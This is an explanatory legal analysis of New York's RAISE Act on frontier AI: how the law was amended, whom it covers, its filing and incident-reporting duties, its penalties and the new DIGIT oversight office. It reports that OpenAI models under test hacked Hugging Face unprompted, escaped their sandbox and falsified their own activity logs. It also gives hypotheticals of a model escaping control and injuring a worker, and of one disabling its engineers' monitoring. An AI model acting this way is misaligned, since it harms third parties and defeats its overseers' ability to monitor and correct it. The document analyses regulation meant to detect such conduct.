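# New York's RAISE Act after signing: the oversight office, the duties and penalties, and the January 2027 start

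## What did New York enact, whom does it bind, and when does it take effect?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report certain serious incidents to the state. As of 6 December 2026, the Act is law, but none of its duties has begun. They start on 1 January 2027, and the largest developers must register with the state by that date, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

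Governor Kathy Hochul signed two quite different versions of the RAISE Act, in December 2025 and March 2026, and the second completely replaced the first. Much of what lawyers and journalists have written about the Act describes the first version.

### How one text replaced another

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. Both houses passed it on 12 June 2025, the Senate by 58 votes to 1, according to the legislative record in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. Governor Hochul did not receive it until 9 December. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, a news item from an association of privacy professionals, explains that a New York governor has 10 days to act on a bill during the session and 30 days outside it, counted from when the governor asks for the bill. The bill would have died if Hochul had not acted by the end of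 the year.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated over the bill before signing it. On 11 December, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) described a draft from her office that replaced the whole bill with wording almost identical to SB 53, the frontier AI law that California had adopted that September. On 19 December she signed the bill as the legislature had passed it and attached a memorandum of objections, in which she wrote that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes this objection and her statement that the legislature had agreed to changes.

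New Yorkers call this arrangement a chapter amendment. Each bill that a governor signs becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws (the RAISE Act was chapter 699 of 2025), and a chapter amendment is a follow-up law that changes that chapter on terms settled beforehand. According to Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Hochul uses chapter amendments by agreeing to sign bills, instead of vetoing them, only if lawmakers promptly revise them as she asks. Although some chapter amendments make only technical adjustments, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out, this one did far more.

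Bores introduced the amendment in the Assembly on 6 January 2026, and Gounardes introduced it in the Senate two days later. The Senate passed it on 28 January, again by 58 to 1, and the Assembly on 11 March; Hochul signed it on 27 March, and it became chapter 96 of 2026, as PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* records. Section 2 of the amendment repeals Article 44-B of the General Business Law, the entire substance of the original Act, and adds a new Article 44-B with ten sections instead of six (New York State Senate, 2026).

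Summaries from before April 2026 may therefore be outdated or wrong. Alston & Bird's careful client summary of the December text, for example, gives a start date of 19 March 2026 and describes tests based on what a developer spends on computing. The law no longer uses those tests. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives a start date of 1 July 2027, which matches neither the December text nor the current one, and cites a version of the bill that the legislature revised before passing it.

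### The effective date

The original bill was to take effect "on the ninetieth day after it shall have become a law". Counting from 19 December 2025, that day was 19 March 2026.

Section 3 of the chapter amendment replaces that phrase with "January 1, 2027". Under section 5, this change of date took effect immediately, on 27 March. The repeal of the old article and the addition of the new one take effect on the same day as the 2025 chapter, which is now 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), in the state's online code, lists the same date beside the new article.

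Hochul signed the change of effective date eight days after the original date had passed. The amendment does not address those eight days, and no official or legal source seems to have done so either. The law firms that wrote up the final text give only the January 2027 date. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, an entry in a policy tracker, lists the Act as entering into force on 19 March "with a grace period", but the duties it includes are those of the amendment, which Hochul had not yet signed. The entry is therefore weak evidence of what the law was during those eight days, and the dates alone do not settle the question.

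### Who and what the Act covers

Section 1420 defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, notes that a model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it later. The law is less clear about whether a company that fine-tunes another company's model must count that company's computing as well as its own. Cooley advises companies in that position to check whether the law applies to them.

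A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, using or intending to use that much computing power. A company meets the definition as soon as it starts training, even if it has nothing to sell yet. "Person" covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, so a government agency that trained such a model would apparently not qualify.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. For 2027, that means revenue in 2026. The revenue can come from any business and any place. An affiliate is an entity that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it.

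Most of the duties turn on catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
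- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under the single-incident rule, a model behind two thousand unconnected thefts of $1 million each would seem to fall short of the threshold, despite $2 billion in total damage, because no single theft comes near it. Section 1423 also excludes declines in equity value, so a crash in a company's share price does not count as lost property.

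The definition excludes risk from information that a model outputs when much the same information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risk from lawful federal government activity, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Section 1425 also limits the Act to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The location of a company's head office does not matter, so a California firm that offers its model to customers in Manhattan has deployed it in New York. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

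Section 1426 exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium in the state. The original bill exempted academic research at accredited universities without requiring them to be in New York. Judging by the wording, a university in another state whose frontier model operates in New York has lost that protection.

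Three invented companies show how the tests combine. Suppose that all of them do business in New York and that the year is 2027.

*Hudson Models* has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations and took in $4 billion in 2026. It meets both tests for a large frontier developer, so every duty in the Act applies to it.

*Catskill Labs* has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had $200 million in revenue in 2026, so it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to register or publish a risk framework. If a company with $400 million in revenue had owned it, their combined $600 million would have made it a large frontier developer.

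*Genesee Software* had $9 billion in revenue. It builds its products on other companies' models and has never trained a model with anywhere near 10^26 operations. The Act does not apply to it, because revenue matters only for a company that is already a frontier developer.

### What changed between December and March

The original Act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), classified developers by their spending. It defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. A "large developer" was anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on such training. The final text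 drops the spending tests and the distillation rule and classifies developers by revenue instead.

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) says the switch to a revenue test benefits start-ups with billions in venture capital and little revenue, and Chinese developers, whose revenue tends to be lower. This is right about the heaviest duties, with two qualifications. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a laboratory inside a conglomerate such as Alibaba would easily exceed the $500 million threshold. Also, the December text put duties only on large developers, whereas the final text, from March, has a lower tier of duties for every frontier developer. If Catskill Labs had spent $150 million on its training run, the December text would have imposed the full set of obligations on it, while the March text imposes only a few. A rival that crossed 10^26 operations for $80 million would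 have had no obligations under the December text and now has those same few.

The final text also lowers the threshold for what the original called "critical harm", from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. But it covers only five kinds of autonomous conduct, whereas the original covered any that would amount to a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

For anyone who wanted the Act to restrain developers directly, the largest loss is the ban on deployment. Section 1421 of the original prohibited a large developer from using a frontier model or offering it to others if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final text has no such rule. When Hochul's draft first circulated, Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* pointed out that a company would have to publish its safety standards and test results but could still release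 a model that had failed the tests. That is also true of the enacted version, unless the release would violate the company's own published framework, which a large frontier developer must follow. If the framework promises to hold back models with certain capabilities, releasing one breaks the law, but each developer decides whether to make such a promise and how strict to make it.

The legislature dropped the requirement for a yearly independent audit in June 2025, six months before the governor's rewrite. The audit and protections for whistleblowing employees both appear in a New York State Senate print of the bill that BillTrack50's *NY S06953* dates to 3 June, but not in the next print, dated a week later, which the legislature passed. Several summaries give a different history. Cooley lists both provisions among those that the March amendment removed, though neither was in the Act that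 Hochul signed in December. Cooley's account of the old spending test also matches the 3 June print, so the firm probably worked from the wrong version. Instead of an audit, the final text requires large frontier developers to disclose how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model.

### What came from California and what New York added

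Most of the replacement text comes from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York adopted its computing and revenue thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk, and its requirements for a published framework and a report accompanying each new model. New York also adopted the option of meeting the incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal rule, though the law firm Davis Polk notes that no such rule exists yet. A company that already complies with SB 53 will have most of the documents it needs for New York.

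The differences, drawn from Cooley's comparison and the bill text and leaving penalties aside, are these:

| Matter | New York, final text | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Registration | Large frontier developers file a disclosure statement that names their main owners | None |
| Cost of running the law | Large frontier developers share it | No such charge |
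| Rulemaking | The new state office may write rules, including further reporting duties | No similar power |
| Territory | Models developed, deployed or operating in New York | No express limit |
| Academic research | Exempt at New York universities and Empire AI | No comparable exemption |
| Whistleblowers | No provision | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers |

The 72-hour deadline is the clearest holdover from the original Act. Berman and Oberfield report that strong efforts to extend it to California's 15 days failed. The rulemaking power may matter more in the long run, since it lets a New York office ask developers for things that California does not, without a new vote by the legislature. In the last row, New York does less than California. The chapter amendment follows SB 53 closely, often word for word, but leaves out its protections for employees who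 raise the alarm.

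## What must developers file and report, and what happens if they do not?

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers have these duties and many others. The attorney general can sue over a breach. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which administers the law within the state's Department of Financial Services, can fine companies for registration and fee violations. The table lists the duties in the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

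| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York; renewal every two years or on a change | DIGIT: $1,000 a day |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | In place from 1 January 2027; yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change | Attorney general |
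| Transparency report | Every frontier developer; large ones add risk summaries | At or before each deployment | Attorney general, against large developers only |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Attorney general |
| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | 72 hours to DIGIT; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Attorney general, against large developers only |
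| No materially false or misleading statements | Every frontier developer | Always | Attorney general, against large developers only |

### Registering and naming the owners

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement lists every name the company trades under, the addresses of its head office and each New York office, three contacts who can answer the state's questions, and the company's main owners.

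A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, meaning anyone who benefits from the shares, even if someone else holds them on paper. It must also list anyone who held such a stake in the preceding five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. Suppose the founder of Hudson Models, the invented large developer from the previous section, owns 30% of it, a cloud provider owns 12%, a pension fund owns 4%, and an investor sold a 7% stake in 2024. While Hudson is private, it must list the founder, the cloud provider and the former investor. If it went public, it would have no one to list because none of them owns 50%.

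The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported facts change materially. Hudson's initial public offering would probably count as a material change.

### Frameworks, model reports and public statements

The central document is the frontier AI framework, which a large developer must write, publish on its website and follow. It must describe how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), the response to critical safety incidents, internal governance, and the use of national and international standards. The developer decides how to address each topic.

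The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Hudson could therefore relax a risk threshold on 1 June, release a model under the relaxed threshold on 10 June, and not publish the new wording until the end of the month. But the transparency report for the model would be due on release, and its summary of the risk assessment might reveal the change.

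A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer can put all this in the system card or model card it publishes with a new model.

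Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. The final text omits two stricter requirements from the original Act. Developers would have had to show their safety protocols to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division on request, with only the redactions that federal law required, and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests (New York State Senate).

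The final text broadens the ban on false statements in one way. The original covered only statements that a developer knew were false or misleading, made in or about the documents the Act required. The final text covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management, so a remark in an interview could break the law. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

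### Models that stay inside the company

A developer needs a transparency report only when it deploys a model, so a model used only by its own staff does not require one. For these models, a large developer must instead send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes and DIGIT accepts. The Act sets no date for the first summary, but three months from the start date would be about 1 April 2027.

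The words "any assessment" may leave a gap, because a company that assessed nothing would have nothing to summarize. But the company's framework must describe how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the framework promises assessments and the company skips them, it breaks the law by not following its framework.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

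Section 1420 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized modification or exfiltration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

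Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of Hudson's best model, Hudson would not have to report the theft to DIGIT until it led to an injury. The original Act required developers to report a theft of weights if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or of learning enough facts to form a reasonable belief that it has. Suppose a Hudson model running factory machinery escapes its operators' control and injures a worker. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a Hudson engineer reads the logs and understands what happened. Hudson now has grounds for a reasonable belief, so its report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If an internal committee formally determines at 5 p.m. on Wednesday that the event qualifies,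 counting from that determination would move the deadline to 5 p.m. on Saturday. The Act has no rule for choosing between the two starting points. Thursday is the safer reading, since otherwise a company could extend its deadline by delaying the committee meeting.

Suppose Hudson discovers at 2 p.m. on Tuesday that the same model is about to endanger workers at a second factory. Developers have 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, so Hudson must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or the fire service, by 2 p.m. on Wednesday. Its report to DIGIT is still due on Thursday.

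The incident report is short and covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents. DIGIT must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

### Would the Hugging Face incident have qualified?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without instructions to do so (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). The RAISE Act was not yet in force, but the incident is still a good test of its definition of a critical safety incident. California's SB 53 defines the term in much the same way, and California officials had to decide whether this incident qualified. Jonathan Snow, of the state's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing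 in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That view does not bind New York, and the analysis that follows is only an interpretation of New York's text.

The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require a death or an injury, and no account of the incident mentions either. That rules out both categories, even though OpenAI did lose control of its models.

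Whether the attack caused harm from a catastrophic risk is less clear. The definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks, and "property" includes intangible property, which may cover data. But the definition also requires a risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in property damage. On a strict reading, such a risk materializes only when the harm is that large, and nobody has reported losses near that scale. On a looser reading, smaller harm would be enough if the attack could foreseeably have become a catastrophe. The answer would depend on the value of what Hugging Face lost and how much worse the attack could have been.

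The deception category fits best. Mission Local cites a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. If they did so to defeat OpenAI's monitoring, they used deception against their developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* argues that California's law excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. New York's law, however, excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", here deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. DIGIT could therefore reasonably find that the exception did not apply, and the question would then be whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

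One of the models was unreleased. If OpenAI had built and run it entirely outside New York, its lawyers could also argue that the Act did not cover it.

In *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, James (2026) describes a ten-day gap between the attack and OpenAI's message to Hugging Face. That gap would not have proved a breach of the 72-hour rule, because when the clock starts depends on what the developer knows. Investigators would have needed to find out when OpenAI's staff first connected the attack with their own test.

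The original Act would have made this much easier. It counted a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user", as a safety incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It required no injury and had no exception for evaluations. European law also seems to reach further. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI did disclose it to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, that California must make sure it receives enough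 information about serious incidents.

### What the public can see

Incident reports are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law, under which anyone can request government records. The exemption also covers copies that DIGIT passes to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange such reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

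The legislature clearly meant to exempt the summaries of internal-use risks from public disclosure as well, but the exemption mistakenly refers to reports under section 1421, while the duty to send these summaries is in section 1422. Someone who wanted to see the summaries could try to use this mistake, but they would have to overcome a separate instruction to DIGIT to limit access to authorized staff, and probably the ordinary exemption for trade secrets.

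The public can read the frameworks and the reasons for changing them, the transparency reports, and a list of the large developers that have registered. The Act bars DIGIT from publishing the contact details in disclosure statements but does not address the ownership details, so it is unclear whether the public will see who owns the private laboratories. From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. An incident in January 2027 could therefore stay out of public view for almost a year and then appear only as part of a total, unless the company or someone else disclosed it.

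### The two penalty tracks

The attorney general can bring a civil action against a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or violates its own framework. The court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The original Act set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million.

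The original version also let the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The final version's section on violations includes only monetary penalties. However, the Act preserves remedies under other laws, and section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law allows the attorney general to seek injunctions against businesses that repeatedly or persistently break the law. Whether a court would use that power to enforce the RAISE Act is untested.

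DIGIT itself enforces the registration and fee requirements. After notice and a hearing, it can charge $1,000 for each day that a disclosure statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. If a company has not paid its cost assessment, DIGIT can also levy an amount equal to what the company owes. It is unclear from the Act whether this amount is the debt itself or a penalty on top of it, so a company that owed $400,000 might have to pay $400,000 or $800,000.

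DIGIT's daily fine would come to $60,000 for a statement filed 60 days late and $365,000 for one filed a year late. A disclosure statement is also a document that the Act requires a company to transmit, and the daily fine comes "in addition to any other penalty", so the attorney general could argue that a company that never registered also owes up to $1 million.

### Would such sums deter anyone?

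Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. A $3 million penalty is about 0.02% of that, or about 23 minutes of revenue. The original maximum of $30 million would have been less than four hours' revenue. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, $3 million is about 2.4% of an average quarter's revenue. But the largest laboratories could treat the fines as a minor expense, especially if complying meant delaying a major release.

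A company that fails to comply risks bad publicity as well as a fine. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments that it had committed to publish, and Fortune reported the accusation in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group could make the accusation because anyone can compare what a company has promised to publish with what it has published since. Publicity is a much weaker deterrent where the duty is confidential, since no outsider would notice a missing summary of internal risks.

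A lawsuit can also burden a company far more than the resulting penalty, because it can force executives to hand over documents and testify. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed poor security practices. The suit came three months after a state official said that SB 53 did not require a report of the incident, so an attorney general can evidently sue a developer that has not missed a required report. It is too early to know whether the case will change how OpenAI or its competitors behave.

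Repeated violations could raise the total penalty, but the amount depends on how a court counts them, and the Act has no rule for counting. If Hudson missed three quarterly summaries, a court might find three violations, with penalties of up to $7 million, or a single continuing violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. Section 1428 fines companies by the day and section 1427 does not, which suggests that the attorney general cannot count each day as a new violation. It is also unclear whether a "subsequent" violation means any later one or only one that follows a court judgment.

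The Act provides no penalty for smaller developers, because section 1427 applies only to large frontier developers. If Catskill Labs, the smaller of the two invented developers, failed to report a critical safety incident, the attorney general would have to use another law against it. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act, because it creates no private right of action, but a person injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

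### The attorney general's new unit

On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit. James said the unit would make sure that AI develops safely and benefits everyone in the state.

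ASSET will also work on enforcing state laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images made or altered with AI. It will draft policy proposals and lend technical expertise to other investigators in the office. EconoTimes reported that James said hiring was under way.

Incident reports and internal-risk summaries go to DIGIT first, and DIGIT need only "consider" passing them to the attorney general. The attorney general will therefore need other ways to learn of violations. One is a secure portal that already accepts anonymous complaints. In September 2026 the attorney general urged people who work at AI companies to use it to report unsafe or illegal practices, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a local news report.

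## What is the new oversight office, and how ready is it?

Section 1420 of the RAISE Act provides for "an office within the department of financial services" that implements the law and reports to the department's head, the superintendent. Governor Hochul's administration chose the name DIGIT, which is not in the Act, announced the office's first full-time employee in September 2026 and opened registration to companies in November. Less than a month before the start date, it is unclear how many people work at the office, what its budget is and how it will bill developers.

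### Why a financial regulator?

DFS supervises much of New York's financial industry. Insurance Business' *New York State Department of Financial Services* lists divisions covering insurance, banking, consumer protection, cryptocurrency, cybersecurity and climate risk, among others. Frontier model developers are not financial companies, and the original Act gave DFS no role in overseeing them.

Under the original Act, developers would have sent copies of their safety protocols and reported safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The final text gives the homeland security division no role of its own, and the attorney general sees incident reports only if DIGIT passes them on. Developers must publish their frameworks but no longer have to send them to any agency.

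DFS's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, came close to making an official case for choosing DFS at a legislative budget hearing in February (Asrow 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). She described guidance that DFS issued in 2024 on AI in insurance pricing, customer service at virtual currency companies, and cybersecurity. DFS had also finished phasing in stricter cybersecurity rules in November 2025. While Asrow led its research and innovation division, DFS tripled the size of its virtual currency team and collected more than $200 million through enforcement. The virtual currency team is probably the best precedent for DIGIT, because DFS had to build up specialist staff for an unfamiliar technology.

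Some lawyers expected DFS to be a tough regulator. Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, pointed to its reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement and contrasted DFS with the emergency services office that California chose. Loring told developers to expect detailed document requests, comprehensive reviews and settlements that could require them to change how they operate.

That forecast dates from 2 January 2026, a few days before the legislature received the final text, and it now looks too strong. Much of DFS's power over a bank or an insurer comes from its authority to license the company and examine its books. The RAISE Act gives DIGIT no express power to examine a developer. Registration resembles a license, since a large frontier developer may not operate in New York without it, but the Act sets no safety test for registering and no grounds for DIGIT to refuse a company.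 DFS's experience may help more with routine work. The companies it regulates already report cybersecurity incidents to it within 72 hours, and it already bills industries for the cost of supervising them.

### From announcement to open portal

Hochul proposed DIGIT in her State of the State address on 13 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reported that it would enforce a set of AI regulations. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) described it as a planned "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance" that would also coordinate work on social media, chatbots and prices set by algorithm. The announcement did not explain the office's structure or authority. Tech:NYC (2026), an industry group, nonetheless welcomed the proposal as "forward-thinking".

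DIGIT's planned remit is therefore much wider than the RAISE Act, which gives it powers only over frontier developers. Asrow told legislators that DIGIT would be "a stand-alone office supported by DFS", with its creation included in the governor's budget for the fiscal year starting in April. The Act puts the office inside DFS and under the superintendent, so "stand-alone" can't mean independent for work under the Act. Asrow's remarks about DIGIT included no staffing or funding figures.

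On 21 September, almost six months after signing the final text, Hochul named Marc Gilman as DIGIT's deputy director. He is the office's first full-time hire and will oversee the Act's rollout. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes him as a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California. The article does not name a director, and it is unclear whether DIGIT has one or has hired anyone else since.

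The registration portal opened on 10 November, 52 days before the registration requirement begins on 1 January. A spokesperson declined to give details of how the state would act against companies that failed to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Under the Act, DIGIT must give notice and hold a hearing before it imposes the daily fine. DIGIT must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed, but the Act sets no date for the first list, and it is unclear whether any company has registered yet.

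On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a state university, with $55 million in donations and capital funding. Chip Dispatch reported that the center will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. That could give DIGIT technical expertise that a compliance lawyer lacks. Frameworks are public, so the center can read them immediately. But the Act does not entitle the center to test unreleased models, and DIGIT would have to decide whether the center's researchers may see confidential filings.

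Besides registration, DIGIT needs a channel for incident reports and a confidential one for summaries of risks from internal use. It won't need the confidential channel until about April, but it could need the incident channel within days of the start on January 1, 2027. That day is a Friday, so a developer that discovered an incident at 9 a.m. would have to report it by 9 a.m. on Monday. It is unclear whether the November portal can already take such reports.

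DIGIT should have a modest amount of paperwork. If ten companies registered and each sent a summary every quarter, it would receive 40 summaries a year, plus any incident reports. Judging whether a company's risk assessment is any good is much harder, and would require people who know how to test frontier models.

### What DIGIT can do with what it receives

DIGIT must review every incident report from a developer. The Act sets no deadline for the review and does not require DIGIT to do anything afterward. It also gives DIGIT no power to approve models before release, block their release, recall them, or order companies to fix faults.

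Suppose Hudson Models, the invented large developer from earlier sections, reports that one of its models has been deceiving its engineers and disabling their monitoring. DIGIT could question the contacts listed in Hudson's disclosure statement, but the Act makes them responsible for "receiving inquiries" and does not expressly require them to answer. DIGIT could also send the report to the attorney general, the police or another agency. It could not order Hudson to stop running the model. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that RAISE Act 2.0, the bill introduced in October, would give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models.

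DIGIT's yearly report, due from 1 January 2028, must include any changes to the Act that DIGIT recommends, as well as the anonymized incident figures, relevant developments, and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The report goes to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and the senior members of two technology committees. Anonymizing the figures may be difficult with so few large developers. If the report covered a single incident that the press had already written about, readers would know which company was involved. To prevent this, DIGIT might leave out details that legislators would find useful.

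### Passing reports to other agencies and states

DIGIT may send incident reports and internal-risk summaries to "other governmental entities". The Act suggests factors to weigh, such as an incident's severity, any continuing danger and the need to coordinate. It does not limit the recipients to New York agencies, so DIGIT could apparently share reports with a federal agency or another state.

Narayan proposes doing this routinely, through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan reasons that AI companies often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model. A state that monitors only public products could miss such risks, but New York will receive confidential summaries about them.

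Sharing could also get incident reports to California sooner, because New York requires them within 72 hours and California allows 15 days. If a developer met New York's deadline and New York forwarded the report at once, California would have it at least 12 days before its own deadline. Without sharing, states with no frontier AI law might never receive a report.

Confidentiality is probably the most serious obstacle. The Act exempts shared reports from New York's Freedom of Information Law, but New York can't exempt them from another state's public-records law. DIGIT would need to check that each recipient could keep a report secret, and developers would probably object if one couldn't. DIGIT must also restrict internal-risk summaries to authorized staff, which is harder to guarantee once copies are in several states. If a private association ran the platform, DIGIT would have to make sure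 only government bodies could read the reports. Because sharing is optional, a cautious superintendent could also decline to do it.

### Federal rules as a substitute

The Act lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of New York's, if a suitable one ever exists. DIGIT would first have to adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to New York's rules or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to New York.

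A developer that wanted to use this route would declare its intention to DIGIT, follow the federal standard, and send DIGIT copies of its incident reports at the same time as it sent them to federal authorities. Failing to meet a federal requirement would also violate the New York law. A federal guideline that is voluntary elsewhere could therefore become binding in New York on a developer that chose to rely on it.

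Suppose a federal agency asked developers to report serious incidents within 48 hours and defined an incident as broadly as New York does. DIGIT could then designate the federal standard, and Hudson could prepare one report for both governments. A federal deadline of ten days would probably not qualify. If DIGIT designated the 48-hour standard and the agency later extended the deadline to ten days, DIGIT would have to revoke the designation, and Hudson would go back to reporting under New York's rules.

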